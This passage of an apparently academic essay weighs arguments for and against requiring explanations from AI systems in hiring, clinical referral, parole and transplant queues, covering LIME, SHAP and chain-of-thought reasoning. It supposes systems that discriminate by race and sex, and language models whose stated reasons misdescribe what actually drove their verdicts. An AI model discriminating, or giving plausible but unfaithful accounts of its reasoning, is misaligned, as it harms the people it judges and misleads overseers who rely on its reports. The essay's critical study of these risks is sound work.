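If the hospital keeps a doctor in charge of the final decision, it will probably expect her to take the blame for a bad one. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that this is often unfair unless she knows why the system recommended what it did.

Baum and colleagues begin by claiming that someone should be morally responsible for a serious wrong. The prospect of blame encourages care, and the victim should have someone who can admit the wrong and make amends. Developers are often poor candidates, because many people contribute to a system and perhaps none of them could have foreseen a particular error. Even the best possible system might treat someone with a rare combination of characteristics unfairly. So Baum and colleagues want a person to make the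 final decision. But responsibility also requires that a person be in a position to know what she is doing (the epistemic condition). Someone who flips a light switch and unforeseeably electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution.

They apply this to Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects a Black applicant called April because an accredited hiring system told him to. The system marked her down for her race and sex. Herbert knows he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination. If he had learned that the system gave great weight to her college, hobbies and postcode, he might have become suspicious.

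In a second version, Herbert, impressed by April's grades, languages and work abroad, puts her in his top three, but the system does not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with exactly these strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, and Baum and colleagues conclude that whatever he does is arbitrary. They argue that the system is pointless when it agrees with him, and that he cannot responsibly use its advice without an explanation when it disagrees.

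The dilemma is less convincing where both sides have a track record, a point that Baum and colleagues partly concede. In the earlier example, the hospital's doctors were right in 85 cases out of 100 on their own and the score tool in 92. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.85 × 0.92, or about 78 per cent, and the chance that both are wrong is about 1 per cent. They therefore agree in about 79 cases and are right in 78 of them, which makes agreement far from pointless. In the 21 cases where they disagree, the tool is right in about 14. A doctor who knows only these figures has a good reason to follow it. (In practice both would tend to fail on the same difficult patients, so agreement would be less reassuring than this.)

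Herbert has no such figures, because a company rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have done. A doctor whose tool has a good test record still faces his first problem. If the tool lowers a patient's score because of the ward that ordered her blood test, the doctor has good reason to trust the score but does not know that she is penalising the patient for her ward.

This argument has the strictest requirement for faithful reasons of all the arguments from fairness and responsibility. Baum and colleagues want explanations to give the information that actually contributed to the recommendation, "not … confabulations", though a few relevant considerations may be enough. If a language model rejected April for her race but wrote that she lacked management experience, Herbert would be worse off than with a bare ranking, because he would have less reason to be suspicious. Baum and colleagues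 also accept that some gaps in responsibility are worth leaving open. If self-driving cars were much safer than human drivers, and a person had no time to consider an explanation before a crash, it might be better to let the car decide.

### Interpretable models and the cost in accuracy

These arguments are easier to accept if requiring reasons doesn't reduce accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that it often doesn't, in her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She objects to adding a post hoc explainer to a complicated model, because the explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation and throw the model away. She therefore proposes that nobody use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version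 of her proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is.

In one of Rudin's examples, a short list of rules using only age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest in data from Florida about as accurately as COMPAS. She thinks such results are common where the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or a blood test. Many different models often fit such data about equally well, and it would be surprising if none were simple.

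Evidence collected by Rueda and colleagues suggests that whether explainability reduces accuracy depends on the task. They report that capsule networks, a type of neural network used on medical images, have achieved satisfactory levels of both. In liver allocation, though, they think doctors still have to give up explanations to get the most accurate predictions. General claims that black boxes are more accurate, or that simple models do as well, are therefore not enough to justify using a black box or banning them. Somebody has to build a good interpretable model for the task and compare it with the black box.

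The hospital's test is too small to show that the score tool is better. The points sheet was right in 88 cases out of 100 and the tool in 92. If these results came from two separate groups of patients, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about 4 points in the sheet's favour to about 12 in the tool's. With 1,000 patients in each group and the same percentages, it would run from roughly 1 to 7 points in the tool's favour, and Rudin's rule would no longer exclude the tool. If the hospital has to use the sheet until someone shows that the tool is better, the seller has a reason to pay for the larger test. This condition is stricter for the tool, but an accurate tool can meet it.

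An interpretable model gives faithful reasons automatically, because the steps a person follows are the ones that produced the output. Rudin's rule does not ensure that those reasons are good, since a points sheet can give points for the wrong things. The rule applies equally to the language model and the score tool, because the language model's written reasons may be as unfaithful as a post hoc explanation. The stricter limit would therefore apply to everything except interpretable models, whether or not the system writes reasons.

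### Objections to a right to explanation

It is hard to say what duty a hospital breaks merely by using a system it cannot explain. The arguments above rest on other duties, such as giving people a chance to contest decisions, governing openly and treating patients fairly. If the hospital can fulfil these without explaining the system, a separate duty to avoid black boxes seems unnecessary. It could let any patient ask a doctor to reassess her, compare the tool's errors across groups, and name an official who will answer for mistakes. Vredenburgh would reply that such measures often need explanations to work, since an appeals process does little for a patient who has no idea whether her score is worth appealing. That is a good reply about appeals, but it does not show that comparing errors across groups also needs an explanation.

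Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, objects that the kind of explanation people have reason to want is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends pursuing the same goods by judging automated decisions on their outcomes instead. This is a serious problem for Baum and colleagues, who need to know what actually led to a particular recommendation. The objection is weaker against Vredenburgh and Lazar, because a government can publish its rules, training data and chain of authority without extracting anything from inside the model. Citizens also could not learn from an account of outcomes who authorised a system or what it was supposed to achieve.

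Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to secure an important good, such as when nothing else would catch an unjustified decision about one person. But they think such cases are "too rare and scattered" to support something as weighty as a right. The best reply is that a small proportion can still be a lot of people, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. If a laboratory mislabels one blood sample in a thousand and the hospital scores 100,000 patients, 100 of them get a score based on somebody else's blood. These errors would hardly change the tool's overall accuracy, and comparing its results for men and women would probably not reveal them. But a patient who learned that her score depended on a test from 4 May might remember that she had no test that day.

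She could make the same discovery, however, if the hospital showed her the data it had entered. The hospital could do this as easily for the score tool as for the language model, without explaining how either tool used the data. If patients had a right to see and correct their data, they could therefore catch many of the individual errors that seem to call for an explanation. They would not catch an error if all the data were correct but the tool gave weight to something irrelevant, such as the ward. To find that error in a single patient's case, someone would have to change the ward in her record and run the tool again, or have a faithful explanation.

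## The view that reported reasons call for additional checks

When the language model flags a patient and adds that her creatinine has risen, the hospital gets two claims. The first is that she is heading for kidney failure, and the second is that the model flagged her because of her creatinine. Either can be false while the other is true. The score tool provides only the first. People who favour additional checks would give both products the same accuracy test, but they think anyone who supplies reasons should also provide evidence that the reasons are faithful.

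The case for additional checks starts from the ordinary rule that people should have evidence for a claim before inviting others to act on it. The test on 100 past patients compared the model's verdicts with outcomes, so it provides no evidence about why the model gave those verdicts, but people will act on the reasons it reports. A doctor who reads that the verdict rested on a new painkiller may conclude that the model did not account for the patient's infection, and raise the risk estimate herself. A patient may use the explanation to decide whether to complain, and an inquiry may treat it as a record of what went wrong. The explanation would mislead all of them if the verdict had actually depended on which ward ordered the blood test.

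Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, use an example about two navy pilots to argue that a good reason is not enough unless it is the one that produced the verdict. One pilot is flying behind the other. The leader may slow down because the cloud is too thick, because the other plane has dropped too far back, or because he has seen something on the ground. These are all good reasons, but the pilot behind needs to know which one it was. Otherwise he will misjudge what the leader does next time, and they may crash. Doctors who use the language model every week are in a similar position, because they learn from its paragraphs when to rely on it.

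### Right and wrong verdicts, faithful and unfaithful reasons

Since each claim can be true or false, there are four combinations:

| Verdict | Reported reason | What happened | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Faithful | Rising creatinine led to the verdict, and the paragraph gives it as the reason | A good reason and, later, a correct prediction |
| Right | Unfaithful | The ward led to the verdict, but the paragraph gives rising creatinine as the reason | A good reason and, later, a correct prediction |
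| Wrong | Faithful | The ward led to the verdict, and the paragraph gives it as the reason | A poor reason, in time to overrule the verdict |
| Wrong | Unfaithful | The ward led to the verdict, but the paragraph gives rising creatinine as the reason | A good reason and, later, an incorrect prediction |

The doctor eventually finds out whether the verdict was right, but she can't tell from the paragraph or the outcome whether the reason was faithful. A right verdict with an unfaithful reason still gets the patient the treatment she needs, but the model's verdicts on later patients may be wrong. Babic and Cohen describe a doctor who orders unnecessary tests so that he can bill for them, and happens to find a rare tumour. His patient is lucky, but nobody should trust his next referral. Similarly, a model that flags patients because they are in the ward with the sickest people will stop being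 accurate when the hospital moves those people to another ward.

Reported reasons are most useful when the verdict is wrong and the reason is faithful, because the doctor can spot the mistake before anyone acts on it. They do most harm when both are wrong, because a good reason discourages her from looking further. (The examples in the table are not the only possibilities. Some patients with rising creatinine recover, so a faithful and sensible reason can accompany a wrong verdict. An unfaithful reason can also be a silly one, and lead the doctor to overrule a verdict that was right.)

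Suppose the model's reasons are faithful in 70 of the hospital's 100 cases. The model was right in 90, so between 20 and 30 of its correct verdicts came with an unfaithful reason, depending on how many of its ten errors also did. The accuracy test cannot detect this, because its result would still be 90 if every reason were unfaithful.

### How LIME explains a single output

Researchers met the same problem earlier with post hoc explainers. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the best known, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), as a method for explaining any classifier. To explain one patient's score, LIME makes many copies of her record, each with some items removed, and runs the score tool on all of them. It then fits a simpler model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few items, and counts the copies most like the original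 most heavily. The items' weights in that sum are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation for a record x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the score tool and g is a candidate explanation from G, a set of simple models. L measures how badly g matches f near x, where πₓ determines how much each altered copy counts. Ω measures how complicated g is. LIME therefore looks for the g with the lowest total of mismatch and complexity. For weighted sums, the mismatch is

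L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy and z′ lists the items it keeps.

The explainer's weights hold only near the case being explained. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by squaring the number of years they have spent in their current job. Ann has spent one year in hers and scores 1, while Ben has spent three in his and scores 9. A straight line fitted closely around one year has a slope of 2, and one fitted closely around three years has a slope of 6. The explainer therefore gives years in the job a weight of 2 for Ann and 6 for Ben, although the bank applied the same rule to both. If a loan requires a score of 9, Ann will calculate from her weight that she needs four more years to gain the missing eight points, when she needs only two.

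Both weights are correct for small changes, but either would be false if the bank presented it as its rule. Babic and Cohen are harsher, and call such explanations "insincere-by-design" partly because they differ from person to person. They compare these explanations to that of a woman who turns a man down, saying she only dates men over six feet, and a month later is dating someone who is 5′8″. That seems unfair to LIME if the bank makes clear that the weights apply only to small changes, but people who want to know how to get a loan will probably be interested in larger changes too.

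Babic and Cohen also imagine a law school that uses a neural network to admit students based on their grades and admission test scores. They fit a straight line to the network's decisions near the average applicant. An applicant with a very high test score of 175 who relied on this line would think a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires about 3.4. The school could fit a new line for her, but then two rejected applicants who compared letters would find different formulas.

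LIME also chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same record can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this randomness as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia, removing patches of a photograph will not reveal this. And if the model's behaviour is complicated even close to the case in question, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest estimating how far the weighted sum departs from the model on the altered copies and showing the user the result. Defenders of this view want additional checks of this kind, and LIME can make this one automatically.

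### How SHAP divides a score between factors

Another popular explainer, SHAP, is based on a method in game theory for dividing a joint cost or gain. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the method with a shared ride that costs $20. If Alice calls the car, it costs $10, and Bob adds $10 when he joins. If Bob calls it, it costs $15 because he has a worse rating, and Alice adds $5 when she joins. Each person's share is the average of what they add in the two cases, so Alice pays (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50 and Bob pays (10 + 15)/2 = $12.50.

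SHAP treats the items in a patient's record as the passengers. Suppose the score tool's average score is 10 when it has no information about a patient. Given only her rising creatinine, the expected score is 30. Given only her new painkiller, it is 20, and given both it is 60. Creatinine adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, while the painkiller adds 10 or 30. The averages are:

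creatinine = ½ [(30 − 10) + (60 − 20)] = 30

painkiller = ½ [(20 − 10) + (60 − 30)] = 20

Together with the starting score of 10, these shares add up to her score of 60. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, proves that only one way of assigning shares to factors meets three conditions. The shares and the starting score must add up to the model's output, a missing factor must get a share of zero, and a factor's share must not fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes at least as much as before.

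An explanation can add up exactly and still leave out what a doctor most needs to know. Creatinine alone adds 20 points to the score, and the painkiller alone adds 10. The other 20 points arise only because the patient has both, and SHAP splits them equally between the two. A doctor who sees "painkiller: 20" cannot tell that the drug adds only 10 points by itself but 30 when creatinine is already rising. She also cannot tell how the score would change if the patient stopped taking the drug, because SHAP compares the score with and without information about the drug, rather than with and without the drug itself.

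The calculation also quickly becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. Twenty factors can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so programs use approximations. Lundberg and Lee describe one common shortcut, which is to assume that the factors are independent. But creatinine and the use of a painkiller that damages the kidneys are not independent, and a program that treats them as independent will include combinations that few real patients have.

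### Explanations that reassure without informing

In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) warn regulators against requiring explanations for black-box medical systems. They argue that the consensus in favour of such a requirement "both overstates the benefits and undercounts the drawbacks" (quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*). They call post hoc explanations "fool's gold" because, in their view, such explanations rationalise an output without helping anyone understand it better.

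Babic and Cohen's later article explains the charge with a story about parole. A judge refuses a prisoner parole, and he asks her clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, sees that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that he was refused because he had not. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether the diplomas influenced the judge. If everyone who got parole had been wearing a blue T-shirt, the T-shirts would have fitted the decisions equally well. Nobody would believe the T-shirt explanation, but the prisoner may believe the one he was given and spend a year studying for a diploma that makes no difference.

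The story slightly understates what LIME and SHAP can do, because the clerk only looks at past decisions. They can change an item in the record and run the model again, as if the clerk could ask the judge to decide the same case with a diploma added. This gives much better evidence, but it only shows how the output responds to changes in the input, and different computations can respond in the same way to the changes tried.

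Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, also doubt that existing methods can tell a doctor whether to accept a particular output. Even a perfect account of how a model reached its output would not show that the output was right. They recommend testing systems thoroughly on many different populations instead. Babic and his co-authors similarly favour clinical trials for high-risk systems, according to *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a blog post about their article. These critics agree that post hoc reasons are untrustworthy, but they would rather do without them than add a duty to check them. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, worry that American and European policy treats explainability as central although the technology remains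 elusive.

Some technical evidence casts doubt on post hoc explanations. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, acknowledge a study in which explainers produced intuitively reassuring explanations for untrained models. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, cites a proof that methods like SHAP can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. All four writers defend post hoc explanation, so they have no motive to exaggerate these results.

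### From explainers to language models

Barez and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to language models in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They argue that a chain of thought can seem to explain how the model reached its answer while omitting or misdescribing what produced it, so people should not treat it as an explanation without further evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, groups written rationales with LIME and SHAP and warns that a persuasive explanation may increase a doctor's trust without helping her tell right outputs from wrong ones.

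LIME's weights are chosen to match the score tool's behaviour, and the closeness of the match can be measured. The language model's paragraph is worse in this respect, because nothing comparable ties it to the computation behind the verdict, and it comes with no measure of how well it matches that computation. It is also much easier to believe, since it reads like a colleague's note.

A chain of thought may be better than a LIME explanation in another respect. LIME runs after the score tool has finished, so its explanation cannot have contributed to the score. A model writes its chain of thought before the verdict and computes the verdict partly from that text, so the written reasons can contribute to the answer. Experiments on how often they do give results that vary between models and tasks. The argument for additional checks requires only that nobody can tell whether the reasons are faithful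 by reading them, not that they are usually unfaithful.

The hospital could do some checks without access to the model's internals. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always explains that they showed no remorse. Lack of remorse may be a good reason in each case, but the judge never applies it to white defendants. Someone who read only one judgment would find nothing wrong. Similarly, a doctor who reads one paragraph at a time may never notice that rising creatinine leads to an alert on one ward and not on another. The hospital could take all the patients whose creatinine rose by a similar amount and check whether the model treated them alike. Any differences would help the hospital decide what to investigate, though they would not prove that the stated reasons were unfaithful, since the patients may differ in other ways.

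### What a simplified account can still do

Defenders of post hoc explanation accept that it is approximate but say it can still be useful. Oh notes that scientists routinely learn from models that simplify the world. He mainly wants to use explanations to understand the thing a model predicts, rather than the model itself. If SHAP attributes a surprisingly large share of many patients' scores to a painkiller, researchers can test whether the drug harms kidneys. The explanation is useful if it leads to a good experiment, even if it describes the score tool poorly. Oh's argument depends on researchers testing what the explanations suggest, and he explicitly excludes generative models, so it does not cover the language model's paragraph.

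Hatherley and colleagues argue that an approximate explanation can give a doctor a functional understanding of a system, meaning that she can predict how its output would change if the patient's data changed. They cite experiments in which explanations helped people make such predictions, and others in which they helped radiologists decide when to follow a system. They also note that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to describe how the experts reached their judgments. They think post hoc explanations are not enough on their own, and want hospitals to combine them with information about a system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses.

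An example from Ribeiro and colleagues supports the defenders. They trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of the held-out test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection. The accuracy test missed this because the test messages had the same quirk, but LIME could expose it without describing the classifier perfectly.

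These defences answer the claim that approximate reasons are worthless, but checks are still needed. An explanation that helps a doctor predict the effect of a slightly higher creatinine level may mislead her about a much higher one, as Ann's did, so someone has to find out which uses it is good for. Hatherley and colleagues also grant Babic and Cohen's point that a good justification is an unreliable guide to action if it was not the actual reason.

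### Would the duty reward developers for saying nothing?

Requiring extra checks on systems that give reasons creates an incentive to stop giving them. The seller of the language model could delete the paragraph and sell only the verdict. The verdicts would be right just as often, but doctors would lose whatever the paragraphs had revealed, such as repeated mentions of a patient's insurer.

This could do patients a good deal of harm. In the earlier example, doctors who read the paragraphs were right in 93 cases out of 100. If they would be right in only 90 with the verdict alone, the paragraphs prevent 300 mistakes for every 10,000 patients. If the seller has to pay for the faithfulness tests and gains nothing from preventing those mistakes, it will probably drop the paragraphs, even if the tests cost much less than the mistakes do.

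Withholding reasons is not always harmful, though. Babic and Cohen think it would be better for the clerk to give no explanation than to blame the prisoner's T-shirt. If the paragraphs are unfaithful and persuade doctors to accept wrong verdicts, the hospital should want the seller to remove the paragraphs. The objection is therefore strongest where reasons help doctors but are expensive to check.

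Letting the seller make a weaker claim would reduce the testing required. Babic and Cohen suggest that the clerk could honestly say that nobody knows why the judge refused parole, but that there were several good grounds for refusing it. The seller could likewise present the paragraph as a list of things for the doctor to consider, without claiming that they produced the verdict, and skip the faithfulness tests. But tired doctors might still read the paragraph as an explanation of the verdict, so the seller would still have to test how they use it.

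Another solution is to require both sellers to rerun their products on altered records, for instance with the painkiller removed, whether or not they supply reasons. A seller that deleted the paragraph of reasons would then avoid only the work of comparing the results with those reasons.

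## The view that standards should attach to the decision, not the system

A patient who can't get an appointment with a kidney specialist has the same complaint whether the hospital ranked her with the score tool, the language model or a doctor's judgement. What she can reasonably ask for depends on what she stands to lose, not on which product the hospital bought. The same score can be used to order a cheap blood test or to refuse an appointment, so a standard fixed to the product will be too strict for the first use or too lax for the second. A product also can't owe anyone reasons, so the hospital and its staff have to answer for the result, since the hospital chose to ration appointments and chose the tool.

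If this view is right, comparing reliable predictors with reason-reporting systems is the wrong way to set standards. But its supporters disagree about what the hospital has to explain and whether an opaque system should be allowed to make a serious decision at all.

### Human procedures around the output

Smart and colleagues, who proposed the human "wrapper", accept that a reliable model can justify a belief, but deny that reliability is enough to morally justify acting on that belief in a way that affects another person. In their view, a morally justified decision must also be defeasible, meaning new information can overturn it. The person affected must be able to contest it, and somebody must be accountable for it.

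The main example is COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners' risk of rearrest. A prisoner who stays in jail longer because of a high score cannot tell the program about extenuating circumstances. The program may accurately predict how many of 10,000 similar prisoners the police will rearrest, but it cannot explain why he would be one of them. Someone with the power to set the score aside therefore has to hear him out.

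At the hospital, a patient might explain that she gave her blood sample the day after running a marathon, which can raise creatinine. The score tool may have no field for this, but staff could add it to her record in plain words and run the language model again. The model's verdict is therefore easier to overturn than Smart and colleagues, writing in 2020, expected of a machine learning model, but rerunning it doesn't make anyone accountable for the new verdict.

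Smart and colleagues say the human procedures should be carefully designed and tested, but they say little about what the procedures should contain. The details matter because review can make results worse. In the earlier example, correct verdicts fell from 92 to 90 when doctors could overrule the score tool. The hospital could limit this loss by letting doctors overrule a score only when the patient offers information the tool did not have.

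### Explaining the decision instead of the decision-maker

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to the principle, common in ethics guidelines, that AI must be explicable. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, because hitting does harm. When she suddenly starts dancing, he accepts "I don't know", since it would be silly to require children to explain everything they do. Similarly, he thinks a bank's fraud detector need not explain why it blocked a card, since the customer can confirm the purchase, but that refusing someone a loan does require an explanation.

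Robbins is stricter than Smart and colleagues about serious decisions, though his view sounds permissive. He wants the person using the system to know which considerations actually contributed to a decision, so that they can accept or overrule it. Machine learning rarely provides this information, so he would not let machine learning make any decision that requires an explanation.

He adds that explanations would make machine learning redundant. To judge a system's reasons, people must already know which considerations are acceptable, and if they know that, he argues, they can write the rules into an ordinary program. Babic and colleagues reply in *Justifiability and AI* that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight each deserves. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and test scores, and still need data to find the best way to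 combine them. This reply works well for a system with a few agreed inputs, though an interpretable model could often do the same job. It works less well for a language model that reads the whole patient record, because nobody has approved everything the model might respond to.

Robbins's examples of harmless uses are also questionable. One is software that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that it is 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. He thinks it cannot cause harm, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. But an operator who comes to depend on the software may miss a case she would once have recognised. Robbins admits that it is very hard to establish that an algorithm carries no risk.

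In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) puts more weight than in his earlier work on whether anyone can check the output. He argues that a doctor needs no explanation of why software classified a mole as cancerous, because a biopsy will show whether it is. No test can show that a hiring system picked the best candidate, so people have to judge the considerations behind the choice. He thinks explainers such as LIME and SHAP cannot supply those considerations because, as Durán and Jongsma also argued, the explainers may be just as opaque as the system they explain.

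The biopsy example works only for moles the software calls cancerous, since a doctor will probably not cut out one it calls harmless. The kidney tool is harder to classify, because the hospital can eventually check its predictions but not whether rationing appointments by them is fair.

### Justifying a place in the queue

Babic and colleagues think people can trust a model that nobody can explain if it is reliable and its use is justifiable. They consider its use justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how that use distributes expected benefits and harms. This case needs only normative reasons, not the motivating reasons that led to the decision.

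They imagine a patient called Tom, whom an automated system has placed low in the queue for a kidney transplant. He could not tell from a list of LIME weights whether this was fair. A justification would compare him with the other patients on how badly each needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many years of life it would add. It might also include absolute rules, such as a ban on considering race.

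In an extreme version, the queue contains 50 Black patients in their twenties, who are healthy apart from their kidneys, and 50 white patients in their fifties, who are all in poor health. The system puts every white patient ahead of every Black patient, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this. They consider the defence that the hospital assigned the places by lottery, but do not settle whether a fair process can justify such an outcome. They suspect the answer depends on context, and a lottery might be acceptable for urgent vaccines but not normally for organs.

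The chance that a real lottery would put all 50 white patients first is about 1 in 10²⁹, so this queue would be overwhelming evidence of some other process. A lottery can justify Tom's place only if the hospital actually held one, so some facts about how the hospital made the decision do matter.

Babic and colleagues support their view with an analogy to appeals in American federal courts. An appeals court usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the judge's stated reasons are legally sound. It does not investigate whether the judge favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor. A reviewer could likewise ask whether good reasons support Tom's place, without asking how the model computed it. A person would have to supply those reasons, because Babic and colleagues doubt that machines should do moral reasoning. The language model's paragraph would therefore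 not count as a justification until somebody at the hospital adopted it and took responsibility for it.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the appeals court would care if the judge had taken a bribe, as Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote. If a bad enough motive matters in court, it should also matter whether a model marked Tom down for his race. A rule that race must never count limits what may influence the ranking, so the hospital cannot show that it obeyed the rule by listing good medical reasons for Tom's place.

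Another of their examples raises the same problem. They describe a transparent program that allocates organs by all the right factors but penalises anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system can reduce people's trust in it. But if the program were opaque, a reviewer might find good medical reasons for each ranking and never discover the penalty.

### Giving the system a different job

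Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, begins by granting that results are what matter. He argues that opaque systems often produce worse results than their accuracy suggests, because people ignore good advice, follow bad advice and struggle to correct mistakes they cannot diagnose. He concedes that if an opaque system still does better than an explainable process, one cannot object to it on the basis of results. But he also accepts procedural arguments, such as Vredenburgh's and Lazar's, which do not depend on results.

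Since current methods cannot properly explain these systems, Buijsman proposes giving them a different job. A system should not output the decision itself, or something close to it, and leave a person to check it. It should contribute in a way that lets the person explain the decision without mentioning the system. He gives three examples:

- In sepsis care, a system suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results that she understands.
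- In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the woman went for more tests.
- At a health insurer, a system approves claims that score above a threshold. An employee examines the rest without AI assistance, and treats them as complicated cases rather than as likely refusals.

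These arrangements avoid the worst problem with asking a doctor to approve a score, which is that she may do so without thinking, but they do not entirely remove the system's influence. The sepsis doctor can explain her diagnosis truthfully, but if the system never suggested the right test, her explanation will not reveal the omission. If only the AI system flagged a woman, she may want to know why she has to come back, and the radiologist who saw nothing wrong cannot tell her. Buijsman answers that people still make the final diagnosis, which is true but does not explain the recall.

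The insurer's arrangement would also burden the kidney clinic's doctors, because it saves much work only where most people get what they want. If the insurer's system approves 800 of every 1,000 claims, employees have to examine only 200. If the score tool sends 100 of every 1,000 patients straight to a specialist, doctors have to examine the other 900 without its help.

The language model might be better suited to a supporting role. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) recommends "pre-conclusive" tools, which help people reason but leave the conclusion to them, and cites a proposal for AI that gives evidence for and against a person's own hypothesis. A doctor could write down her provisional diagnosis and ask the model for evidence against it. She could then check its claims about the patient's record, and it would matter much less whether the text faithfully described the model's computation.

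### Explaining why the hospital relies on the tool

When a doctor does act on a score, somebody can at least explain why the hospital trusts it. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call this an institutional explanation. Rueda and colleagues wanted something similar for the public, but Theunissen and Browning want the developers and the hospital to tell doctors what the tool is for, which patients it suits, how medical staff influenced its design, and when its next test is due. They regard computational reliabilism as essential, but think it doesn't adequately cover how a tool works in practice.

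They illustrate this with a neural network that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors distrusted it because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The prediction was accurate because hospitals treated asthma patients sooner and more intensively. An explanation tool would probably have identified asthma as the main factor, which would have left the doctors just as puzzled. They needed to know that the prediction applied only if each kind of patient received the usual level of care. Without that information, a doctor might have sent asthma patients home because of their low risk scores, depriving them of the care that made those scores low.

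Institutional explanations also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when hospitals had little else to go on. They think that relying on it without testing was no longer acceptable eight months later, when the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed.

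They also describe a friend whose cancer had been treated successfully with gruelling chemotherapy. Her doctors pressed her to have another round because a system predicted that it would make a recurrence much less likely. The doctors could not tell her how the developers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it. That information would have helped her weigh the prediction against the misery of more chemotherapy, even though it would not have explained why the system made this prediction about her.

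### Does the doctor give her real reason?

Suppose a doctor sees a high score, refers the patient to a specialist and writes that she did so because of rising creatinine. If she would have referred the patient without the score, this may well be her real reason. If she would have waited, she has given a good reason but left out what changed her mind. She may not know which is true, since people are often wrong about their own motives. The hospital could find out by asking doctors to record a decision before they see the score. If a doctor changes her decision after seeing the score, her explanation should mention it.

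Babic and colleagues accept reasons given after the decision, because a justification does not claim to describe what caused it. They acknowledge that people can produce false justifications, but argue that requiring a justification gives critics something to test. Suppose a hospital says that it treats the sickest flu patients first, and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The justification may stand if the white patients are sicker, but may not if doctors are failing to recognise illness in Black patients. This argument is convincing for policies, which produce many outcomes to examine, but less so for a single patient, because a doctor can usually find a good reason for either decision.

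Robbins does not think a good reason is enough. If an algorithm labels a man dangerous because of his race, his race does not justify the label, even if he is dangerous. Buijsman has the best practical answer, because a doctor who has not seen the score cannot be rationalising it.

A doctor who has relied on the score can honestly tell the patient that her score was high and that the tool was right in 92 of the 100 cases in the hospital's test. This would not satisfy Robbins, who imagines a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient, and someone who defends the mistake by saying she is the best heart surgeon in the world. Her record does not explain why she left the sponge. But it would be a reason to follow her advice before an operation, when nobody yet knew whether she was right. The doctor with the score also has to decide before anyone knows whether the tool is right.

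The language model makes rationalisation easier because a doctor can copy its explanation, whereas with only a score she has to write her own. The patient might then receive a sensible explanation, signed by a doctor, that describes neither the doctor's thinking nor the model's computation. So even if the hospital requires the same kind of explanation for every referral, when the system supplies reasons it also has to check that doctors are writing their own.

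### Decisions that nobody reviews

If the hospital's tool alerts doctors only to high scores, nobody looks at the low ones, so the tool decides those cases alone. Robbins would not allow this if the decisions could seriously harm patients. Buijsman allows a system to act alone when it gives people what they asked for, as the insurer's does, and thinks its reliability is enough justification in those cases. This reasoning doesn't apply when a low score leaves someone without an appointment.

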